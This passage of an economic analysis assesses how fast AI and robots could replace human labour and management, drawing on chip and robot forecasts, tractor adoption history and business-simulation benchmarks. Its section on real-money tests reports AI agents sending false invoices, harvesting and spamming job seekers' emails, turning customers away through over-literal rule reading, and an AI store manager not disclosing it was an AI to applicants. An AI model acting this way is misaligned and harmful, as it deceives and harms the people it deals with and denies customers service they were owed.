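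So far these shortages have slowed growth without stopping it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Electricity supply has kept up as well. The record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, down from 1.9 kilowatts two years earlier.

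These figures allow a rough test of whether a billion digital workers by the autumn of 2028 is realistic. If chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world would have about 215 million H100-equivalents by then. At 1.1 kilowatts each, they would need about 240 gigawatts, half of average US electricity use. If chips kept getting more efficient at the rate OpenAI has seen, they would need about 110 gigawatts. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* similarly concludes that energy is less of an immediate obstacle at modest levels of use, but could matter if AI quickly came to do about half of the world's work.

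Money looks like a tighter limit than power. Amazon built a data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, that was at one point the largest Epoch AI had identified. It cost $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Even at half that price, adding 175 million H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2028 would cost over $4 trillion. AI companies currently spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centers.

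Investors will pay for that only if the agents earn the money back. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the chips made through 2027 were used for paid work at today's prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But if the companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So either demand will grow faster, prices will fall, or many of the chips will be used for something else. A glut would make agents cheaper and help them spread, but it would discourage companies from building the next round of data centers. How soon there are a billion digital workers therefore depends partly on how quickly firms find uses for the first hundred million.

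Even if construction were delayed by several years, digital labor on the scale of the world's office workforce would probably be available in the early 2030s. All these estimates count only tasks that AI can complete, so they don't measure whether it could do office workers' jobs.

### How well robots work now

Robots have improved quickly but still need people nearby. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This was a proof of concept on a task the company had chosen.

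A 96% success rate means one failure in 25. A robot handling one part a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If each failure took a person two minutes to fix, one person could look after about a dozen robots. That would eliminate most of the jobs on the line, though not all. But if each failure damaged a part or stopped the line, a 96% success rate might be useless.

Robots are less reliable when the task is new to them. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model that was not built to control a robot, but in a simulation it did not have to deal with worn parts, slippery floors or people getting in the way.

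Driverless taxis are the clearest case of machines doing a whole physical job for paying customers. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, gave about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and roughly 450,000 by that December, when it had around 2,500 cars. That is about 26 rides per car per day. Remote staff can advise the cars, but nobody sits behind the wheel. Waymo's fleet was still tiny then compared with the world's taxi fleets, so even where machines can do a job, many more of them have to be built before they can do most of the work.

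### From thousands of robots to a billion

The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers. A robot that works 20 hours a day, every day, works as many hours as three and a half full-time employees, so about a billion capable robots could in principle match the hours of all human workers. Growing from 100,000 robots to a billion is a 10,000-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings.

If the world reaches 100,000 capable robots at the end of 2027 and their number then doubles every six months, there will be a billion by mid-2034. Doubling every year would take until 2041 to reach a billion, and doubling every two years would take until 2054.

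The research firm Omdia counted only about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, and many of those went to laboratories and demonstrations. Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new ones in 2024 and 4.66 million in use, but most are arms fixed in place that repeat one programmed movement. The number in use grew by 9% that year, a rate that would double it about every eight years. At that rate, 13.3 doublings, or a roughly 10,000-fold increase, would take over a century.

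Humanoid production should grow much faster than that for a while, because it starts from almost nothing and manufacturers already know how to make motors and batteries. The last doublings are much harder. If the stock doubled every year, manufacturers would have to build 500 million robots in the final year, more than five times the number of vehicles the world now makes annually.

### Robots that build robots

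*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that growth could speed up instead. In the past, a country that kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to work with them. If robots could do almost all skilled physical work, they could mine materials, make parts, and build factories and power plants, so the stock of machines could keep doubling without more human workers.

Robots should also get cheaper as more are made. According to the same paper, solar panels have become more than 200 times cheaper per watt since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. This means the price fell by about 27% each time capacity doubled. If robots followed the same path from $50,000 each, they would cost about $700 after 13.3 doublings. They probably won't get that cheap, because the metal, magnets and batteries cost money however efficient the factory is.

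How much faster the stock could double depends on two quantities. One is *T*, the years of robot labor it takes to make a new robot, including its share of the mining and factory construction. The other is *D*, the delay in years between doing that labor and the new robot starting work. If a share *s* of all robots make other robots, the stock grows at a rate *r* that satisfies:

*r* = (*s*/*T*) × *e*^(−*rD*)

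With no delay, the doubling time is 0.69 × *T*/*s*. The table assumes that half of all robots make other robots.

| Labor per new robot | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a two-year delay | 13.3 doublings with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 months | 29 months | 32 years |
| 5 weeks | 7 weeks | 10 months | 11 years |

Cutting the labor tenfold makes the robot stock double ten times as fast if new robots start work immediately, but only about three times as fast if they start after two years. Cheap robot labor is therefore not enough to double the stock every few weeks. That would also require building mines and factories much faster, and a new mine commonly takes more than ten years from discovery to production.

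Materials could also limit robot production. If each robot needed two kilograms of rare-earth magnets for its motors, 500 million robots would need a million tonnes, several times what the world now produces in a year. Engineers can design motors without these magnets, but such motors tend to be heavier or less efficient. AI might find better designs, and shortages would encourage the search for them, so materials seem more likely to slow the later doublings than to cap the number of robots.

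The feedback would also start late. Hundreds of millions of people work in manufacturing, so robots would add very little to the labor available for making robots until there were at least ten million of them. Reaching that number from 100,000 takes 6.6 doublings, half the number needed to reach a billion. During those doublings, people would have to build the factories and do most of the work in them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that the start would be fairly gradual, though it expects AI to shorten this stage by designing the robots and managing the people who build them.

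## The delay between a machine that can do the work and its use

Having enough chips and robots does not mean that firms will use them. Many earlier machines took a long time to spread. In the closest precedent, where machines replaced living workers, American farmers took about forty years to switch from horses and mules to tractors.

### Horses, mules and tractors

Manufacturers had sold gasoline tractors since 1902, but American farms still had only about 246,000 of them in 1920. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*) and fell to fewer than 3 million by 1960. The 1954 agricultural census counted 4.69 million tractors and about 4.1 million horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

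Early tractors could do only part of a horse's work. They were good at plowing, which took about 60% of the power needed to grow wheat, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. But they were too heavy and too low to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, so farmers kept horses for that. A tractor that could do both jobs didn't go on general sale until 1925. Rubber tires, which made tractors useful for hauling, followed in 1932. In 1940, four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

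Horses also got cheaper as tractors spread, because farmers wanted fewer horses and lower crop prices made them cheaper to feed. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Lower horse prices slowed the adoption of tractors even where few farms had them. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices had halved in five years. Some tractor dealers in California took horses as trade-ins and shipped them to the South.

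Wages mattered too, because farming with horses takes more human labor than farming with tractors. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved in the early 1930s and doubled in the 1940s. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers always choose the most profitable method, unhindered by habit, ignorance or lack of credit. Given the actual wages, prices and tractor quality, the model still reproduced the slow spread of tractors. By this account, farmers switched to tractors when it became profitable. The historian Sally Clarke disagrees. She calculated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who had a tractor, there was another who should have bought one but hadn't.

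The disagreement matters for AI because an adoption delay starts only once a machine can do the job at an acceptable cost. If Manuelli and Seshadri are right, tractors took much of the forty years to reach that point. Forecasts of AI capability already include the equivalent wait, so adding forty years to them would count that wait twice.

Farms also had to change to suit the tractor. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had added land, 120 acres on average. Many others plowed their neighbors' fields for a fee.

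Farmers' new investment shifted to tractors much sooner than their total stock of pulling power did. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15–30% of the new pulling power that farmers acquired in most years, although they still supplied most of the power in use. Breeders abandoned horses decades before farmers did. In the main breeding states that Olmstead and Rhode examined, the number of licensed stallions and jacks typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade after 1915. Hiring is the nearest equivalent for people, so if AI is replacing workers, employers might hire fewer young people well before total employment falls.

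### The speed of adoption

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*0)))

Here *t* is the year, *t*0 is the year when the share reaches 50%, and *r* sets how fast the share rises. The share reaches 10% at *t*0 − 2.2/*r* and 90% at *t*0 + 2.2/*r*, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/*r* years.

Fitting the curve to Olmstead and Rhode's figures for tractors' share of farm pulling power gives *r* = 0.133 and *t*0 = 1935.

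| Year | Tractors' share of farm power | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 10.8% | 12% |
| 1930 | 40.0% | 34% |
| 1940 | 64.8% | 66% |
| 1950 | 87.7% | 88% |
| 1960 | 96.6% | 97% |

At that speed, going from 10% to 90% takes 33 years. The share of farms with a tractor rose more slowly, with an *r* of about 0.10, which gives 43 years. Large farms bought tractors first, so tractors supplied most of the power before most farms had one.

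The curve has two weaknesses. It assumes that everyone eventually adopts, although *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) sets out a more general version that allows adoption to level off below 100%. It also works best for counts of how many people or firms have adopted a technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) reports that technologies generally stop following the curve when the measure includes how much each adopter uses them. That is a problem for AI, because a firm can use a little of it or a great deal.

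### Electric motors and other technologies

Factories took about as long to switch to electric motors. The economic historian Paul David compared electrification with computers in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Around 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* from Faster, Please!. By about 1920 they supplied half, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper. Growth from 5% to 50% in 21 years gives an *r* of 0.14, at which going from 10% to 90% takes 31 years.

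David attributed the delay to the need to change the factories themselves. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory was built on several floors around one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Many old factories still worked well enough that rebuilding them early would have been a waste.

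Delays between countries have been longer still. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The delays varied widely. In the paper's 2008 version, the average was 47 years and the standard deviation was 39 years.

Fink and colleagues extended the data and found that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000. Part of that fall may be due to the short period covered by the newer data, since no country can yet have waited more than about 26 years for a technology invented since 2000.

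These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how long it then takes to spread. AI chatbots reached most countries almost at once, so their spread within countries matters more. Technologies have usually taken 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, according to research that Manuelli and Seshadri cite, but steam locomotives took 54 years and hybrid corn only 4 to 12. Farmers could plant hybrid corn in the same fields with the same equipment, so they had much less to reorganize than a factory owner did.

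### How far AI has spread

Estimates of AI adoption in 2026 range from 88% to less than 1%, depending on what they count.

The highest adoption figures count anyone who uses AI at all. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The same report gives 28.3% for the United States, which ranks 24th. The two figures almost certainly come from different measures, because only 23 countries rank above the United States. Both measures presumably count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe as a user.

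In a survey that Stanford HAI cites, 88% of organizations used AI in 2025, and 70% used generative AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or supply chain. But in nearly every function, fewer than 10% had deployed AI agents.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey included many small firms and asked a stricter question: whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in the fall of 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. This gives an *r* of about 0.54, at which going from 10% to 90% would take eight years. If the trend has held, the share is now about 18% and would reach 90% around the end of 2033, though this is a long extrapolation from two data points.

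| Technology and measure | *r* | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Tractors, share of farms | 0.10 | 43 |
| Tractors, share of farm power | 0.13 | 33 |
| Electric motors, share of factory power | 0.14 | 31 |
| AI, share of American firms using it in production | 0.54 | 8 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.37 to 1.1 | 4 to 12 |

The AI figure is most comparable to the share of farms with a tractor, since both include owners who have barely begun to use the machine. The share of work that involves AI is much smaller, at 3.4% of work hours in the baseline that Karger and colleagues used.

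Few occupations seem to use AI for most of their tasks. Somerstep and colleagues matched nearly 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to an official American list of the tasks in each occupation. They found AI use in at least three-quarters of tasks for only 0.4% of occupations. Anthropic's similar analysis of its own users' conversations gave 4%. Both estimates are probably too low for late 2026, because many of the conversations were with much older models.

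None of these figures measures the hours of work that people have handed over completely to AI. A programmer who chats with an AI throughout an eight-hour day adds eight hours to the count of hours worked with AI. If an agent replaces the programmer, those hours disappear from the count. The count could therefore rise at first and then fall as AI takes over more of the work.

Suppose AI becomes able to do most office work in 2030 and is already doing 10% of it by then. It would be doing 90% by about 2038 if its use grew at the rate in the Census figures, or by about 2063 if its use grew as slowly as that of tractors. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected a pace closer to that of tractors.

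### Effects on young workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used American payroll records to compare occupations with many tasks that generative AI can do, such as programming, with less exposed ones. After generative AI became widespread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the others. The estimate had grown to 16% by November 2025, according to Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026). Employment of older workers in the same occupations changed little.

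That is roughly what we would expect if AI were replacing workers the way tractors replaced horses, with hiring falling before any large drop in total employment. But an ordinary slowdown would look similar, because a firm that expects weaker sales usually stops hiring, which shuts out junior staff, before it lays anyone off. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

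Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard checked whether the Danish firms that adopted AI were the ones that cut back, which helps separate these explanations. They found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not strongly linked to whether the employer had adopted generative AI. This is the most serious evidence against the Stanford interpretation, although a firm that has not adopted AI might still hire fewer juniors because it expects to use AI later.

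The evidence on pay is also unclear. Davis (2026) found that employment in American sectors highly exposed to AI has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, while wages there have not fallen. If AI were making workers less valuable, their wages should eventually fall, as horse prices did. But average pay can hold up for a while if fewer of the lowest-paid junior workers are employed. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the overall mix of American occupations had changed little.

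Stanford HAI reports that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024. Of all the groups in these studies, young programmers seem the most likely to have lost jobs to AI, because AI codes well, but even for them nobody has measured how much of the fall AI caused.

A third of the organizations surveyed expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, while almost half expected little or no change. In nearly every business function, the expected reductions were larger than those already made.

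### Call centers

Call centers are a good place to look for job losses, because chatbots can already handle many customer questions. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which had followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

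A loss of 5.3% in almost three years is modest. Studies that Stanford HAI cites found that AI made customer support workers 14–15% more productive. If every call center achieved a 15% gain and customers called no more often, employment would fall by 13% even if AI handled no calls on its own. So either many centers have not yet adopted AI effectively or demand has grown.

Firms in some countries are still hiring. The Philippine industry association says its contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. That figure includes work other than answering calls, and some of the growth may have come from companies moving jobs out of richer countries, so the Philippine industry can grow even if the global total is falling.

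### Productivity and the labor share

The strongest evidence about AI's effects comes from studies of particular tasks. Besides the gains in customer support, Stanford HAI cites gains of 26% in software development and 50% in marketing output. Gains are smaller for work that needs deeper reasoning. Some evidence also suggests that people who rely heavily on AI build their skills more slowly.

National statistics show no clear jump in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

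The task studies and the national figures can be reconciled because AI could work very well where people use it and still have almost no visible effect on the whole economy. If people use AI in 3.4% of work hours and it makes them 25% more productive in those hours, total output per hour rises by less than 1%. Spread over three years, that is under 0.3 percentage points a year, which ordinary swings in productivity can easily hide.

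The US labor share, measured as employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to a record low of 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Karger and colleagues used a higher starting point, 55.5%, because they defined the labor share differently.

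The labor share had been falling since about 2000, long before generative AI. AI may also be lowering it without replacing workers, because the companies that sell chips and computing power have made large profits from the AI boom. Separating that effect from replacement would require data on individual industries, including how much each uses AI.

### Whether organizations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capability. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on work that can be checked and on open-ended work, and much of the work of reorganizing a firm is open-ended.

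Tawil groups Kapoor and Narayanan with "the patient", who expect AI to change work over several decades. Their reasons include AI's unpredictable mistakes, its trouble with unusual cases and its difficulty in learning on the job. Firms also have to redesign their procedures, retrain their staff and decide who answers for errors, much as factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors. While 88% of organizations use AI, only a single-digit percentage have deployed agents in most functions. That gap fits this argument well, although it could also exist because agents good enough to deploy widely are very new.

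Some jobs may never be fully automated, however well firms adapt. Li and colleagues expect that, for many tasks, leaving the hard cases to people will remain the cheapest choice. If so, adoption in such work would level off below 100%.

People who expect fast adoption reply that firms can install AI as software. A farmer who bought a tractor in 1920 had to buy another one to get the improvements of 1925. Tractors on American farms were about three years old on average in the early 1920s and 8.5 years old by the mid-1930s, so many farmers were working with outdated machines. A firm that rents AI over the internet can switch to a better model in an afternoon. If slow improvement was a main reason tractors took so long to spread, as Manuelli and Seshadri argue, this difference could shorten the delay for AI by many years. The advantage is much smaller for robots, which firms have to buy and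 maintain.

AI might also do some of the reorganizing. An AI agent can rewrite a company's software, document its procedures and train its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. This could speed up the technical part of the change considerably. AI is less likely to settle which department should lose its budget, or to discover what employees know but have never written down. Managers may also need a year to find out whether a new way of running a department works, even though new software can be tested in hours.

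New firms could avoid these problems. Tawil describes the fear that "AI-first" businesses, built around AI from the start, will undercut older competitors and force them to lay off staff. If such firms started with 1% of a market and the ratio of their sales to older firms' sales doubled every year, they would have half the market in under seven years, even if no older firm changed anything. This seems plausible for software or bookkeeping, but it would be harder in hospitals or railways, where a newcomer needs buildings, licenses or track.

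Newcomers do not always beat established firms, and in the tractor industry they lost. There were 186 tractor manufacturers in 1921, including Ford. By 1929, eight established makers of farm equipment had 96% of the market for wheeled tractors, up from 26% in 1921. Olmstead and Rhode suggest that these companies learned to build engines more easily than car makers learned to serve farmers. Established firms today have a similar advantage in knowing their customers. But the equipment companies kept their customers by building tractors, so competition can speed up adoption even when the newcomers lose.

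## How management decisions pass from people to AI

The people who run a firm assign tasks, check how well they are done, hire and fire, set prices and budgets, and choose what the business should be. They also answer in court when things go wrong. One person may do all of these jobs in a corner shop, but firms can hand most of them to software one at a time, and many have started.

### What software already decides

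| Part of management | What software does in some firms | What people usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating tasks | Assigns rides and deliveries, drafts shifts | Exceptions and complaints |
| Monitoring | Counts parcels, tracks vehicles, scores calls | Deciding what to do about poor work |
| Hiring and firing | Ranks applicants, flags workers for dismissal | The final decision |
| Prices and budgets | Reprices airline seats and online goods all day | Limits on prices, and most budgets |
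| Strategy | Supplies forecasts and analysis | The choice itself |
| Legal responsibility | Nothing | All of it |

Researchers call what the first few rows describe "algorithmic management". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, and published the results in 2025. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, as did 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

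Like high figures for AI adoption, these figures probably exaggerate how much control has passed to AI, because they count a firm whether its software tracks a few vans or runs the whole depot. Much of the software also isn't AI in the modern sense. Most of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but 28% worried that it was unclear who was accountable when a tool got something wrong.

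In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon said the company's system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override the system. Software could therefore start the process of dismissing workers who pick items from shelves well before robots could do their job.

### Running a simulated company

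Budgets and strategy are harder to hand over to AI, partly because the effects of a bad choice may take months to appear. Researchers therefore mostly test AI on simulated companies, where a year can be simulated in hours and bad decisions don't put real jobs at risk.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave AI agents a fictional software company with $1 million in cash, no customers and 500 days to make as much money as possible. The run ended early if the cash ran out. The agents set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers. They could search the company's records but could not see how satisfied customers were or how much they would pay, so they had to infer both from sales, cancellations and complaints. They paid most costs immediately but received most revenue weeks later, while competitors kept raising customers' expectations.

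Sixteen models had three attempts each, and 25 of the 48 attempts ended in bankruptcy. Only three models ever finished with more than $1 million, and each of them went bankrupt at least once.

| | Cash at the end of best attempt | Bankruptcies in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | $15.8 million | Not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
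| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 |

The program that beat all the AI models uses no AI. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and buys computing capacity according to recent use. It had a large advantage because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of its rules in the simulator and kept the best, which no founder of a real company can do. Still, its result shows that a good strategy was simple enough to write down in advance, and that no model found one as good while the company was running.

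The simulation's length was only part of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues cut it to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more money than it started with, although a company with no customers might need longer to recover its initial costs. Competition also mattered, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better once the researchers removed the competitor.

### Why AI did better at running a football club

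*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models each run a simulated football club for 20 seasons. The models bought and sold players, negotiated contracts, invested in facilities and answered to a board that could fire them. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.9 on average, compared with 95.5 for a program that had access to every player's true ability and every seller's lowest acceptable price.

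This looks far better than the CEO-Bench result, but much of the contrast comes from the tests' design and scoring. CEO-Bench measures results in dollars, while FM-Bench adds the logarithms of a club's honors, its gain in value and its squad's value, and logarithms shrink large differences. Fable 5's shortfall of 4.6 points would put it about 13% behind on each measure if spread evenly, or mean about 23% fewer honors if it all came from honors. On a logarithmic scale, Fable 5's best CEO-Bench attempt would rise from 80% to 92% of the rule-based program's result.

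The two benchmarks also compare models with different kinds of programs. In FM-Bench, a sensible hand-written program that could not see the hidden information scored only 17, and nearly every model beat it easily. CEO-Bench used the best hand-written program found in a search. FM-Bench, a football simulation, is also more forgiving. Every club starts with the same budget as its rivals, the simulator sends the manager a summary at each decision, and a manager who loses the job can return up to three times, with a score penalty.

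A model's result in one benchmark is a poor guide to its result in the other. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, came second in FM-Bench but lost over 95% of its money in its best attempt at CEO-Bench. Claude Opus 4.8 came third in CEO-Bench and twelfth in FM-Bench. If skill at running one simulated business transfers so poorly to another, it may not transfer well to real businesses.

FM-Bench offers only a weak comparison with people. Six people, none of them a professional manager, played it for the first time. Four permanently lost their jobs in the game before it ended. The best player spent about ten hours on it and scored 74.6, below 12 of the 15 models.

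The models needed a median of 30 offers to sign one player and didn't learn what sellers would accept, even after hundreds of rejections. In a shared league where the models competed with each other, Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes that it should spend its idle cash on better players, but it finished with a huge amount unspent. Ten different models won that league at least once, whereas the best models playing against fixed opponents had won the title year after year. An AI manager that dominates slower rivals may therefore lose much of its advantage once those rivals use AI too.

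Forgetting is another common problem. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated a startup in which about a third of the clients secretly demanded far more work than they had agreed to. The agents could recall only their 20 most recent turns and what they had written in a notebook. In two-thirds of attempts, they never wrote down which clients to avoid. Seven of the 12 models lost money, although the best, Claude Opus 4.6, turned $200,000 into $1.27 million on average.

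Even so, scores are rising quickly. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* measures how much money a model has after running a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,500 in the September 2026 results, compared with $9,600 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that had done well in CEO-Bench.

### Real customers and real money

The newest models still lose money running businesses with real customers. Starting on November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and ran five online businesses for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website. The agents had 77 hours without human help, and all 15 businesses lost money.

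| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model spent only $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times and turned away customers because it read a rule about delivery times too literally. Fable 5.2 did sell things, mainly energy reports for builders and printed programs for funerals, but it spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people.

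Three days is a very short time to judge a business, since most new shops lose money in their first week. The losses also don't include the cost of running the models. Even so, the test shows how much the choice of goal matters when AI is in charge, because an owner who rewarded such short-term profit would get a manager that does nothing.

Careless instructions can produce worse behavior. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave each of seven agents $300, a computer and orders to make as much money as possible within 72 hours. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Another agent was idle for more than 40 hours. Few human employees send false invoices, partly because they could go to prison for it.

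### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs' shop, Andon Market, has lasted much longer than these tests. Besides the $100,000, the company gave its AI manager, Luna, a three-year lease and a corporate card in spring 2026. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is far from the best model now available. In its best attempt at CEO-Bench, the same model started with $1 million and ended with $38,000.

Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and sometimes offered them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, and it turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. The people it hired greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

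Some of its errors were merely funny. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that a different AI manager, at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. The baristas put the AI's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

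Other failures happened because so much depended on Luna. When two psychiatric researchers tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline and the employee in the shop wasn't authorized to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. Human managers can be absent too, but most would let staff take payments while they were away.

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the employee handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026). Luna had kept giving the employee warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first suggested a formal warning and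 recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

So people started, steered and finished the process. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Andon Labs, not Luna, is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. In its launch post, the company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", according to Fortune (2026).

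The shop has not made a profit, which was its one goal. Luna predicted a profit within three months, though the founders told KTVU this was unlikely. According to a Japanese summary by technews (2026), *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, Andon Labs wrote in September that the shop and the café were still losing money and that rent and wages were high. It added that both businesses had improved with each better model. Andon Labs' office vending machines, which have no rent or sales staff to pay, had become profitable by the end of 2025.

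It's hard to say how much of the shop's loss is Luna's fault, because many new boutiques lose money and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, suspects that the shop exists mainly to advertise Andon Labs. If so, the publicity could be worth more to the company than a profit, and the company would have less reason than an ordinary owner to fix what goes wrong.

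### Laws that keep people in charge

Andon Labs could not legally have made Luna a director. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a human being, and British law requires at least one to be. These laws do little to regulate how directors reach their decisions, so a board could approve whatever an AI recommended. But its members would still owe the company a duty of care, and a court might find that they had breached it by doing so.

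The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a gap in some American laws would let someone set up a limited liability company, write into its rules that it must follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days.

Liability also gives firms a reason to keep people involved. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A firm that can't shift the blame to its software will want people to check decisions that could lead to large lawsuits.

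Europe has the strictest rules on firing by software. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Software may recommend ending their contract or suspending their account, but a human must make the decision. Workers can also demand an explanation and a review. The directive doesn't cover workers in an ordinary warehouse. The EU's general data protection law gives them a weaker right, with several exceptions, to avoid important decisions made by software alone.

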